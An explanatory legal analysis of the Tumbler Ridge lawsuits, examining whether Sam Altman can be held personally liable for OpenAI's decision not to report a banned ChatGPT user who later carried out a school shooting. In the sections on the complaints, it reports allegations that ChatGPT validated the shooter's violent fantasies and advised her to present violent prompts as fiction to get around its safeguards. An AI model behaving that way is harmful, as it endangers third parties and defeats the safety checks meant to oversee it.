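# The personal claims against Sam Altman in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

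## The shooting, the flagged account and the lawsuits

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are 41 civil cases in the United States federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting on February 10, 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in northeastern British Columbia, Canada. The shooter had used ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. Eight months before the attack, OpenAI closed her account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Bereaved families, survivors and public bodies in British Columbia are suing the company for damages, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. To win against Altman, they must prove facts that they don't need to prove against OpenAI, and he could win even if the company loses.

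### The attack

According to the authorities' account, as summarized by The New York Times (2026), Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother (a half-brother, in other reports) at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. She then killed herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports eight dead and 27 wounded. The Times reports that she shot only two other students, so most of the 27 were presumably hurt in some other way.

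One of the wounded was Maya Gebala, aged 12, who was trying to lock the library door to protect her classmates, according to the Western Standard. Her family sued twice, first in Canada and then in California. In the first lawsuit, which Fortune described in *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), they said she was shot three times at close range and has a brain injury that will leave her permanently disabled.

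### The account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged Van Rootselaar's account. According to one of the complaints, the label was "gun violence activity and planning" (Brumfiel, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Staff reviewed the conversations, and the company deactivated the account.

OpenAI admits that it considered going to the police but did not. McIntyre reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) that, according to the company, the threat fell short of its threshold for notifying them. OpenAI described that threshold in an April 2026 blog post as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but it may have used different wording in June 2025.

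According to a summary published by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), a specialized safety team at OpenAI found a credible and specific threat against real people and urged the company's leadership to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which had jurisdiction. The complaints allege that leadership overruled the team. OpenAI disputes much of the plaintiffs' account of its internal decision-making, and no court has made a finding on the matter.

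The two versions overlap more than the tone of the filings suggests. In both, people inside OpenAI raised whether to tell the police, and the company did not tell them. The versions differ on who decided against a referral and why. The identity of that executive matters a great deal in a suit against Altman, but it would matter little in a suit against OpenAI alone, since the company answers for its managers as a group.

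After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The company then contacted the police itself. The complaints allege that OpenAI again did nothing while the same conversations continued.

The parties also dispute what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter. Gebala's complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model the suits focus on, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". OpenAI answers that the plaintiffs quote selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter over 1,800 times and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. OpenAI also said that she complained about the newer versions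 in the fall of 2025, and that her use then dropped by more than 90 percent. The refusal count does not show what ChatGPT wrote when it did not refuse. The magazine Mother Jones reported that some of those replies included advice on getting around OpenAI's moderation.

### Altman's letter

In April 2026, about a week before the first American suits, Altman published a letter of apology in a local newspaper. He wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the account that OpenAI had banned in June. He also promised that the company would work with all levels of government to help prevent anything similar from happening again.

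In the letter, Altman admitted only that OpenAI did not tell the police about that account. The company had already acknowledged this by early March, so the letter added only an apology and his signature. In the admission he wrote "we", without saying who made the decision or when he first heard of the account.

### The suits, in order

Altman was not a defendant in the first lawsuit, which was filed in Canada. Gebala's mother, Cia Edmonds, sued on March 9 in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, on behalf of herself and her daughters Maya and Dahlia. The Western Standard lists five OpenAI entities as defendants: OpenAI Group PBC, the OpenAI Foundation, and the limited liability companies OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI GP.

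Seven weeks later, on April 29, Edelson PC, the firm of the Chicago lawyer Jay Edelson, filed seven suits against both OpenAI and Altman in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, where OpenAI is based. According to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, the suits were filed on behalf of five people who died and two who were injured. The claims include negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Edelson said the same day that his clients would likely seek more than US$1 billion, as Chiang reported in *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

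Gebala's case is *M.G. v. Altman*, No. 3:26-cv-03704. The defendants are Altman and three OpenAI entities. The short title names only Altman among them because he is listed first on the cover page, and the order of the names has no legal effect.

The second wave came in early September, with 30 suits by students, teachers and a principal who were in the school during the attack. Bond reports that all 30 were filed on September 2. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI, Sam Altman face new lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, counted three filings that day, with 30 planned in total, and by September 4 The New York Times was reporting 30 new suits that week. It is therefore safest to treat September 2 as the date the wave began. These plaintiffs were not shot, so their injuries differ from those in the April cases. Their complaints also went into more detail about OpenAI's internal chain of command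 and alleged that Altman had a role in the referral decision. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

On September 21 the Province of British Columbia announced its own suit in the same court. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that the Province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, described the suit as "running parallel" to the families' cases. The Province alleges that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. Officials say any proceeds would support the community, including building a new school. Sharma said the Province was suing in California because OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account.

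Seven, thirty and one make 38, but by November 19 McIntyre was reporting 41 suits, with the local school district among the plaintiffs. The district might account for one of the three additional suits, but a court order of December 3 refers to a single complaint by the "British Columbia entities", which suggests that the Province and the district sued together. The others may come from further families or survivors, but that is a guess, and the total of 41 is more reliable than any breakdown of it.

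Several law firms are working on the plaintiffs' side. Edelson PC filed the April suits and leads the representation of the victims and families. Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, a Vancouver firm, also represents them. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, credits the firm with dozens of the American filings. The Province retained CFM Lawyers in Vancouver and Stranch, Jennings & Garvey in the United States.

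### What the court has before it

Nearly everything public about Altman's part in these events comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. A complaint sets out what the plaintiff alleges happened, which laws the plaintiff says the defendant broke and what the plaintiff wants, but it doesn't prove the allegations. Plaintiffs usually write it before they have seen the other side's internal documents or questioned a witness under oath, which is a serious handicap in a dispute about who decided what inside a company.

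A defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the start. In deciding it, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and considers whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. The judge does not assume that bare conclusions are true, so a complaint that says "the defendant was negligent" must also allege facts that make negligence plausible. Whichever way the judge rules, the ruling does not establish whether the alleged facts are true.

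OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals is also of limited use at this stage, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss does not weigh one side's evidence against the other's. As a partial exception, the judge may read in full any document that a complaint quotes or attaches. The complaints quote the chats, and the British Columbia complaint attaches the complete logs, which is probably why OpenAI is arguing about the chats now.

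OpenAI and Altman filed their joint motion against all 41 suits on November 18. They argue that neither had a duty to warn the police, and that the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots. In September, OpenAI had already asked the court to leave the cases to the courts of British Columbia.

As of early December 2026, the cases are before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, and no court has decided whether any claim against OpenAI or Altman is valid. On December 3, she rejected the defendants' reasons for sealing the shooter's conversations in full and ordered the plaintiffs to publicly file their amended complaints with narrow redactions.

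### Why suing OpenAI is not the same as suing Altman

The law treats a company as a person separate from the people who own and run it. OpenAI can own property, sign contracts and owe money, and anyone who wins a judgment against it collects from its assets. Its owners can normally lose only what they invested. Its officers, the executives who run it, normally do not have to pay its debts, even debts that resulted from their own decisions, because they were acting for the company.

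This arrangement has a practical purpose. Few people would buy shares in a business they do not control if they could lose their homes over an accident at one of its sites, and few would agree to run an airline or a hospital if every claim against it also put their savings at risk. But a victim may find that the company cannot pay and that nobody else is liable.

The protection covers the company's debts but not a person's own wrongs. Delaware's corporation statute, which governs OpenAI Group PBC, has a similar rule for shareholders, who are liable for the corporation's debts only through their own conduct.

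If a courier firm's van has bad brakes and hits a cyclist, the driver is liable if he was careless. The firm is then liable too, because an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The chief executive, who was at headquarters and knew nothing about the van, is not liable, because the driver's employer is the firm, even if she is his boss. But if a mechanic had told her that the brakes had failed and she sent the van out anyway, the cyclist would also have a claim against her, based on her own conduct.

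The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs face the same problem as the cyclist. Proof that OpenAI's staff recognized a threat, or that the company kept quiet about it, would be relevant to OpenAI's liability, but it would not make Altman liable without some further fact that ties him to the wrong. The judge can therefore dismiss Altman and keep the company in the case. The judge is much less likely to dismiss OpenAI and keep Altman, because OpenAI would ordinarily also be liable for any wrong he committed in his work as chief executive.

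## What the complaints say Altman himself did

The complaint filed for Maya Gebala, *M.G. v. Altman*, ties Altman to the shooting through two decisions. It alleges that he rushed out the GPT-4o model in May 2024, and that he and other leaders chose in June 2025 not to tell the police about the shooter's account. The complaint is much more specific about his part in the launch than about his part in the later decision, although the later decision is much closer to the shooting.

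### The launch decision

Paragraphs 16, 20, 53, 126 and 137 allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's release to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, cut safety testing to about a week to meet that date, and overruled staff. Earlier lawsuits over ChatGPT contain the same allegations.

These allegations can be checked against OpenAI's records, which presumably include a launch calendar, a testing schedule and employees' messages about both. An email in which Altman set the launch date would directly prove his involvement, but the claim would be seriously weakened if the emails showed that someone else set it.

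Connecting the launch to the shooting is harder. Nobody alleges that Altman had heard of Van Rootselaar in May 2024, 21 months before the attack. The plaintiffs have to argue that longer testing would have shown that GPT-4o tended to go along with violent users, that OpenAI would then have fixed this, and that the fix would have changed what Van Rootselaar did.

The complaints that became public in December contain many allegations about how the chatbot behaved. Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, reports that ChatGPT allegedly told the shooter that fantasies of terrorism and sadistic violence were a "valid fantasy lane". One of these complaints also alleges that ChatGPT advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Such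 replies could support the argument that the product was defective, but they don't show that a few more weeks of testing in 2024 would have caught the defect.

According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs also claim that updates in the fall of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content, which OpenAI disputes. Altman's alleged haste in May 2024 can't explain updates that OpenAI made more than a year later. To hold him personally responsible for those updates, the plaintiffs would need to point to something else he did.

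### The referral decision

Paragraphs 6, 7, 30 and 37 to 39 of the M.G. complaint, which deal with June 2025, allege that "Altman and his leadership team" chose to stay silent to protect OpenAI's planned stock-market listing and Altman's job.

This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 65, where the plaintiffs say they do not yet know which leaders made the decision, and so do not know that Altman did. They say they will identify those leaders through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

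Read charitably, "Altman and his leadership team" may mean the company's top executives as a group, with paragraph 65 leaving open which of them took part. Federal rules let plaintiffs allege things they can't yet prove, provided they expect discovery to produce the evidence and say so. This makes sense in a case where the defendant holds nearly all the records. But on that reading, the earlier paragraphs name Altman because he ran the company and contain no independent information about him.

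The alleged motive doesn't show what Altman himself did. Any executive who owned shares would want to protect the listing, as would many employees. Fear for his job would be particular to Altman, but it would matter only if he knew about the account in June 2025. The timing also slightly weakens the plaintiffs' argument, because OpenAI didn't complete the restructuring that created OpenAI Group PBC until October 2025, so a listing was still some way off when the company decided against a referral. However, bad publicity can also hurt a private company's valuation.

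### How the allegation changed

The 30 suits that began on September 2 focus on a different person, Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist who is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. They allege that his team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, overruled the investigators who wanted to call the police. According to Bond, the complaint of Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher at the school, alleges that Lehane, or someone who answered to him, made the decision and that it was "ratified by Sam Altman".

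Ratification means approving another person's act after the fact, so that it counts as one's own. Altman's alleged role has therefore shrunk since April, from choosing silence to approving someone else's choice. It has also become more definite, because in the new version investigators recommended a referral, global affairs refused, and Altman then approved the refusal.

The sentence also contains the words "on information and belief", which mark an allegation the plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand. Rushlow's lawyers were not claiming to have a witness who saw Altman approve anything. They appear to infer that he approved this decision from a general claim that he approves such decisions. According to Bond, the complaints describe Lehane and Altman as the people who sign off on whether a safety concern goes to the police. The sentence about this particular decision opens with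 "As a result".

That inference depends on the claim about procedure. It would be quite strong if a written policy required the chief executive to sign off on police referrals, but weak if Altman had only a general power to step in, as chief executives usually do. A company with hundreds of millions of users may also flag far too many accounts for its chief executive to review each one, although a case that divided the staff would be more likely to reach him than a routine one.

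British Columbia's suit, filed on September 21, again alleges that Altman made the decision. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on The Guardian's reporting, says the Province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The two versions may differ only because different lawyers wrote this complaint, but they describe different conduct. Altman would have had to know about the safety team's recommendation and reject it to overrule the team, while he could have ratified the refusal just by learning of it later and approving.

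The Province also alleges that, after the shooting, Altman promised reforms in his letter to the community and never followed through, despite the attorney general's efforts to engage with him. Weichel reports that when the attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the suit, she also said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government. In a February letter, OpenAI had told Canadian officials that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, was improving its detection of repeat violators and planned direct contact with Canadian authorities. OpenAI wrote that letter before Altman made his promises, so it doesn't show that he kept them. Nothing Altman did or failed to do after February 10 can have caused the attack. The allegation is more relevant to the Province's request for a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

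### The amended complaints

The plaintiffs rewrote their complaints in the fall, but the new versions stayed mostly out of public view while the defendants fought to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. Bot Mutiny reports that on December 3 Judge Corley set December 8 as the date for filing the new complaints publicly.

Mark Stacey, whose wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school, filed one of the complaints. EconoTimes gives December 8 as the filing date, but that is probably when the public version was filed, since the judge had already discussed the amended complaints in a December 3 order. McIntyre describes an October 29 filing by Stacey, which may be the original complaint.

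The amended Stacey complaint alleges that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the recommendation was rejected twice. According to EconoTimes, the complaint doesn't name whoever rejected it. Who did so could matter a good deal for Altman, because a second rejection by a more senior manager would mean the dispute was moving up the company toward him. If the same manager refused twice, it may never have got close to his level.

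The alleged motive is now concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation. The allegation about the stock-market listing apparently remains part of the case, since OpenAI still denies it in its motion to dismiss.

The unsealing has so far revealed far more about Van Rootselaar than about Altman, because the dispute was over her chats. Those chats can't show who at OpenAI read them or what an executive decided afterward. Internal emails and messages might show that, but the plaintiffs would normally get those through discovery.

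The following table sorts the main allegations by what they actually attribute to Altman.

| Kind of allegation | What the plaintiffs allege | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Specific act by Altman | He moved the GPT-4o launch, cut safety testing to about a week and overruled staff | M.G., paragraphs 16, 20, 53, 126, 137 |
| Specific act by Altman, together with others | He and other leaders overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact police | Province, September 21 |
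| Act by unnamed "leadership" | "Altman and his leadership team" chose silence, but the leaders who decided are not yet known | M.G., paragraphs 6, 7, 30, 37–39 and 65 |
| Inference from his position | He approves referral decisions, so he ratified this one | Rushlow, September 2 |
| Motive | Protecting the stock-market listing and his job | M.G., paragraphs 6, 7, 30, 37–39 |

The Province is the only one in the table to allege that Altman personally rejected a recommendation about the shooter's account, so the source of its allegation is worth examining.

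### The Wall Street Journal report

The Province cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal after the shooting as its source for the claim that leaders overruled the safety team. The Journal's reporting in February 2026 also first made the flagged account public.

Second-hand accounts of that reporting are less clear about Altman than the Province is. Bot Mutiny, in a summary that draws on TechCrunch, says the Journal reported that OpenAI flagged and banned the account after Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. It also says staff debated alerting the police and decided against it, but it names no executive. The summaries don't show whether the whistleblowers told the Journal that Altman was among those who decided against alerting the police, or whether they spoke only of "leaders" and the Province's lawyers added his name.

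The difference matters because the complaints are not independent of one another. If several of them rest on the same conversations between a newspaper and a few employees, repeating the allegation in 41 lawsuits adds no evidence for it. At trial, the plaintiffs would need testimony from the employees or documents that show the same thing, not just the article.

Those employees may be fairly easy to find. McIntyre reports that in a November 5 filing about where the case should be heard, the individual plaintiffs argued that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. That point also helps them here, because a federal court in San Francisco can readily order people who live nearby to testify.

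The number of employees is less clear. According to the M.G. complaint, the leadership overruled twelve employees. By November, McIntyre was describing a claim about two employees who reviewed the account, considered the threat of violence credible and advised telling the authorities in Canada. Both numbers could be right if two people did the review and about ten more joined the discussion. The larger number is more useful to the case against Altman, because a chief executive might well hear about an argument among a dozen employees, while two reviewers could disagree with their manager without anyone further up noticing.

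One former insider, Tim Marple, has spoken publicly under his own name, but he criticized how AI companies are regulated, not Altman. Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that works to identify AI risks. He told NPR that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He said the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Marple might be able to explain how referrals worked in 2024, including whether they ever went to the chief executive, but nothing in Bond's report suggests he was still on the team in June 2025.

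### What OpenAI denies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's most detailed public answer on the day of the September suits. He called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigations team and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for referrals. He also denied that political or public-relations considerations played any part.

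If Kwon is right, the September account is wrong about who made the decision. That would not clear Altman, because he could have ratified a decision by Kwon's staff as easily as one by Lehane's. Kwon accused the plaintiffs' lawyer of making false claims about "individuals who were not involved in the process", but Lehane is the only one he named in the statement Bond quotes.

According to EconoTimes, the company went further in its motion to dismiss, saying that Altman was not involved in the referral decision and that the decision was not meant to protect OpenAI's valuation, public image or a stock-market listing. EconoTimes dates the motion to December 6, but McIntyre reported the defendants' joint motion in November, so this may be a new version or a public copy of the earlier one. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and the denial would be more credible if better sources confirmed it. The denial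 is also a lawyers' statement in a brief, not sworn testimony, and Judge Corley can't rely on it to reject the plaintiffs' version at this stage. She is due to hear the motion on February 11, 2027.

OpenAI's account of the referral threshold also bears on the case against Altman. In a letter to Canadian officials dated February 26, 2026, the company said that its human reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which it gave as the standard for a referral at the time. The plaintiffs say the reviewers did find a credible threat and leaders overruled them. If the letter is right, there may have been no recommendation for Altman to overrule and no refusal for him to ratify. The case against him over the referral decision therefore depends on the plaintiffs first showing that the reviewers found a credible threat and were overruled.

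Both accounts could be partly true. The reviewers may have thought the threat credible but not imminent, and may have wanted to call the police anyway. The chats Johnson describes would fit this. In the spring of 2025, before OpenAI flagged the account, Van Rootselaar allegedly told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass casualty attack and enjoyed the thought. She added, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't." A reviewer could reasonably have found that alarming without calling it imminent planning. In another exchange, she allegedly asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, in Alberta, and later wrote that she was going to do it. If that exchange was in the account in June, it would be much harder to argue that it didn't show imminent planning, but Johnson gives no date for it.

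Some of the worst material came after the June 2025 decision and so can't have influenced it. About six months before the attack, Van Rootselaar allegedly asked whether people would idolize her as a female shooter. According to the amended Stacey complaint, she received her last message from ChatGPT on February 10, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". By then she was using her second account. What anyone at the company should have done in June 2025 depends on what was in the first account.

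It is still unknown when Altman first heard of that account. His apology, Kwon's statement and OpenAI's letter to the Canadian officials, as reported, give no date. The denial in the motion doesn't settle the question either, because Altman could have had no part in the decision and still have learned of it a day later, or he could have first heard of Van Rootselaar after the shooting. An employee's message to him in June 2025 would strongly support the plaintiffs' version of events. Without one, they will have to show some other way that he knew.

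## When an officer answers personally for a company's wrong

Under California's participation rule, a chief executive is personally liable for his company's wrong if he took part in it, directed it or authorized it, but not merely because he runs the company. California courts also apply the rule to officers who knew of a danger under their control and did nothing about it. The rule fits Altman's alleged part in the launch decision fairly well, but it fits his alleged part in the referral decision only if he knew, or perhaps should have known, about the shooter's account before the attack.

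California law may not apply. Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, Judge Corley may have to decide which law governs a shooting in Canada.

### The test for officers and directors

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn* (1986). Frances T. owned a unit in a condominium complex that had a wave of burglaries and robberies in 1980. After a burglar broke into her home that spring, she and her neighbors asked the owners' association for more lights. The board had done nothing by late August, so she installed her own. The board ordered her to remove them because it had not approved them. They shared a circuit with her original outside lights, so when the manager told her to stop using them, she had to switch off both sets. She did so on October 8, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her.

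She sued the association and its directors. The trial court dismissed the whole case, but the Supreme Court voted four to two to revive the negligence claims against both. It said a plaintiff can hold a director personally liable by showing that he "specifically authorized, directed or participated in" the harmful conduct. Or she can show that he knew, or reasonably should have known, that a hazard under his control could injure her, and that he negligently failed to deal with it. Either way, she must also show that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what he knew would have acted differently.

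Frances T. had a claim on both grounds. The directors had made a break-in more likely by ordering her to remove the lights. They had also left the area dark for months, although they knew about the crime wave, the burglary of her home and the residents' complaints.

The court relied on *Dwyer v. Lanan & Snow Lumber Co.* (1956) for the second ground. In that case, a sawmill's manager told its president that a line was poorly secured and might fall, as it had before. The president took no precautions, the line fell on someone, and he was personally liable. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want to prove much the same about Altman, with OpenAI's investigators in the manager's role. But in both *Dwyer* and the case that relied on it, someone had told the people in charge about the danger, so neither decision shows how far "should have known" reaches when they haven't been told.

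The court also limited the rule in ways that help Altman. A director's general authority over a company's affairs does not make him personally responsible to everyone the company might hurt. A plaintiff could allege that directors had "explicitly or implicitly ratified" virtually anything a corporation did, and the court did not think that was enough. It also protected directors who reasonably follow expert advice or leave a decision to a subordinate better placed to make it. They are liable only if their conduct was "clearly unreasonable" given what they knew at the time.

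Frances T. would have to prove that each director had been negligent in his own conduct, and any director could respond with evidence that he had opposed the decision or taken no part in it.

The two dissenting judges would have protected the directors under the business judgment rule, which shields directors who make honest mistakes in running a company. Justice Stanley Mosk feared that a stricter standard would discourage people from serving on boards. The majority replied that the rule covers a director's duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Shareholders choose to risk their money on the directors' judgment, but someone injured by a director's carelessness usually hasn't made that choice. Altman therefore can't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that he honestly thought an early launch was good for OpenAI.

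### Physical injury and financial loss

Sixteen years earlier, in *United States Liab. Ins. Co. v. Haidinger-Hayes, Inc.* (1970), the same court had found an officer not personally liable for negligent work he had done himself. V. M. Haidinger, the president of an insurance agency, set the price of a liability policy for a wharf company. The trial court found that he should have expected claims and expenses to exceed 110 percent of the premiums. To make a reasonable profit, the insurer needed them to be no more than 60 percent. It lost more than $137,000.

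The Supreme Court agreed that both the agency and Haidinger had been negligent, but it held only the agency liable. The insurer was the agency's client, and Haidinger owed his duty to do the job properly to his own company. The court added that earlier decisions had mostly limited officers' liability for taking part in a company's wrong to cases of physical injury. The citation tracker Go Syfert lists a 2025 decision from the Northern District of California that quotes the 1970 statement of the rule. The Tumbler Ridge cases are pending in the same district.

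This distinction helps Maya Gebala and the families of the dead, whose cases are about gunshot wounds. Its effect is less clear for the plaintiffs in the September suits who were in the school but were not shot, because psychological harm is neither a financial loss nor the kind of injury the older cases dealt with.

The Province of British Columbia has the most trouble holding Altman personally liable. Much of the money it wants appears to be for public costs, such as a new school. If it sues him for negligence over those costs, he can cite *Haidinger-Hayes* because they are financial. The families' injuries are physical, so they could adopt the Province's allegation that Altman overruled the safety team, but they would need a basis for it.

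### Approving what someone else did

An officer can take part in a wrong without carrying it out himself. The main authority for this is the California Court of Appeal's decision in *PMC, Inc. v. Kadisha* (2000), which concerned a start-up that made plastic food containers. Its founders had managed a rival company and allegedly took its designs and customer information when they left. Neil Kadisha and two of his in-laws bought half of the start-up for $1.25 million, took three of the five seats on its board and later installed a new president.

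When the rival sued them personally, the investors said they had not used any stolen secrets themselves. The court answered that they did not have to have designed the containers themselves, because "knowing consent to or approval of" unlawful acts could count as participation. It sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the investors were liable.

There was plenty of evidence that the investors knew about the theft. Before they invested, they had heard that the rival was suing the founders for $50 million and that a judge had issued a preliminary injunction. They relied on an internal investigation that found no continuing misuse, but the man who ran it had never spoken to the start-up's founder, Paul Winkler, or read the testimony in which Winkler admitted taking a computer disk of product specifications. The court said that the investors couldn't rely on a reassuring report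 if they already knew about the theft.

For Altman, when the investors in *Kadisha* got involved may matter as much as what they knew. They arrived after the original theft but could still be liable because the company kept using what its founders had taken. OpenAI's silence also continued, from June 2025 until the attack in February 2026. If Altman first heard of the account in October, for example, he would have missed the original decision but still had four months to reverse it.

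The comparison is limited because stealing trade secrets is an intentional wrong, and California's trade secrets statute expressly covers people who had "reason to know" of the theft. Neither point applies straightforwardly to a claim that an executive was careless about a stranger's threats.

### Why the plaintiffs don't need to pierce the corporate veil

An officer's personal liability for a company's wrong is legally separate from piercing the corporate veil, though people often use that term for any claim against an executive. Piercing the veil makes a company's owners pay its debts because the company was never truly separate from them. In California, the plaintiff usually has to show that the owner and the company shared interests and finances so completely that they were one business, and that treating them as separate would be unjust. Typical evidence includes the owner paying household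 bills from the company's account or setting up the company with too little money for the risks it took.

That would be a poor fit for OpenAI, which has its own board, staff and outside investors. The plaintiffs do not need to prove any of this. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Frances T.* that a director who takes part in a wrong is liable for his own conduct, whether or not the company was properly run.

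Nor do the plaintiffs need the rule that makes an employer liable for its employees, since OpenAI is the employer, not Altman.

Judges sometimes conflate piercing the corporate veil with holding an officer liable for personally taking part in a wrong. In *Kurapia Inc. v. Sod and Seed Inc* (2025), a trademark case in the Northern District of California, the judge discussed veil piercing while deciding whether the defendant's chief executive had personally taken part in the infringement. The distinction still matters because evidence that OpenAI was a real and well-funded company would defeat an attempt to pierce its veil, but would not defeat a claim based on evidence that Altman overruled the safety team.

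### What ratification requires

Deidre Rushlow's September complaint relies on ratification, which requires that a person know of the decision he is said to have approved. In general, he must also know the important facts about it. Under California's Civil Code, as quoted in a California Law Revision Commission memo about contracts, a person can ratify an act by keeping its benefit "with notice thereof".

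Altman would therefore need to have known that investigators thought the user might hurt real people, that they wanted to call the police and that somebody had refused. Knowing only that OpenAI had closed an account over violent content would not be enough. He could not have learned what the investigators thought, or that they had been refused, from a monthly count of banned accounts, for example.

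The word "ratified" also poses a technical problem, because ratification normally applies to an act done on the ratifier's behalf. If Lehane's team or anyone else at OpenAI rejected a referral, they did so for the company, so Altman's approval would most naturally make the rejection the company's decision. To make Altman personally liable, the plaintiffs need his approval to count as participation, as approval could in *Kadisha*.

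*Kadisha* discusses an older case in which a court used the word "ratified" about an individual executive. In *Bancroft-Whitney Co. v. Glen* (1966), the president of a law-book publisher secretly recruited his own staff for a competitor. The California Supreme Court held the competitor's president, John Bender, personally liable because he "was aware of or ratified" most of the disloyal acts. But Bender had also cooperated in the scheme and benefited from it. Nobody has yet described Altman doing anything comparable over the referral decision.

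Ratification may not be the plaintiffs' best theory. If Altman learned the facts before February 10, they could argue that he knew of a danger and failed to act, without showing that he approved anyone's earlier choice. If he learned them afterward, his approval could not have contributed to the deaths. Altman also apologized for the decision in the April letter, which doesn't help to show that he approved of it.

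### What the complaint has to say

At this stage, the plaintiffs' complaint must allege enough facts to make Altman's involvement plausible, not just conceivable. The US Supreme Court set that standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete. The customers inferred an agreement because the companies had stayed out of one another's territory. The court found that insufficient because it was just as consistent with each company deciding on its own to stay out.

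Two years later, in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, the court applied the standard to people at the top of an organization. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained after the September 11 attacks, sued the former attorney general, John Ashcroft, and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, over his treatment. He alleged that they had known of and condoned it because of his race, religion or national origin. Ashcroft and Mueller were legally responsible only for their own conduct, and the court dismissed these allegations as conclusions unsupported by facts. The precedent is very useful to Altman's lawyers, although that case was about discrimination and the Tumbler Ridge cases are mainly about negligence.

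The plaintiffs can cite *Starr v. Baca* (2011), in which the federal appeals court for California and other western states allowed an inmate to sue the Los Angeles County sheriff, Lee Baca, over an attack in jail. The court added that if both sides offer a plausible explanation, the case should continue. The inmate's complaint listed earlier deaths and injuries, along with a long public record of reports and warnings that had reached Baca. So far, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have no comparable record of what reached Altman.

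Rushlow makes her allegation "on information and belief." The same appeals court accepts such allegations when the defendant holds the relevant facts or when other information makes the belief plausible (*Soo Park v. Thompson*, 2017). OpenAI plainly holds the facts about its own decisions, so the phrasing alone does not defeat her allegation. But judges usually want some reason to think the belief is right, and Rushlow offers only the general claim that Altman signs off on referrals. Her allegation would be much stronger if she could point to an earlier case that had gone to him.

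The phrase "Altman and his leadership team" in Gebala's complaint is also weak because federal judges often reject complaints that attribute an act to a group of defendants without saying what each of them did. In *Frances T.*, an allegation that each director had taken part was enough, but that was a state case under California's more generous pleading rules. Judge Corley must apply the federal rules even to claims under California law. Frances T. also had stronger facts, since she had sent the board her own requests and had spoken at one of its meetings.

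In recent rulings, courts have given little weight to a chief executive's title. In *Kurapia*, the plaintiff argued that the defendant company's head "clearly had knowledge" of the infringement because he was its chief executive and only director. The judge found no factual basis for this in the complaint. It is hard to see why the same inference would succeed against the head of a company with thousands of employees when it failed against the only director of a seed and turf business.

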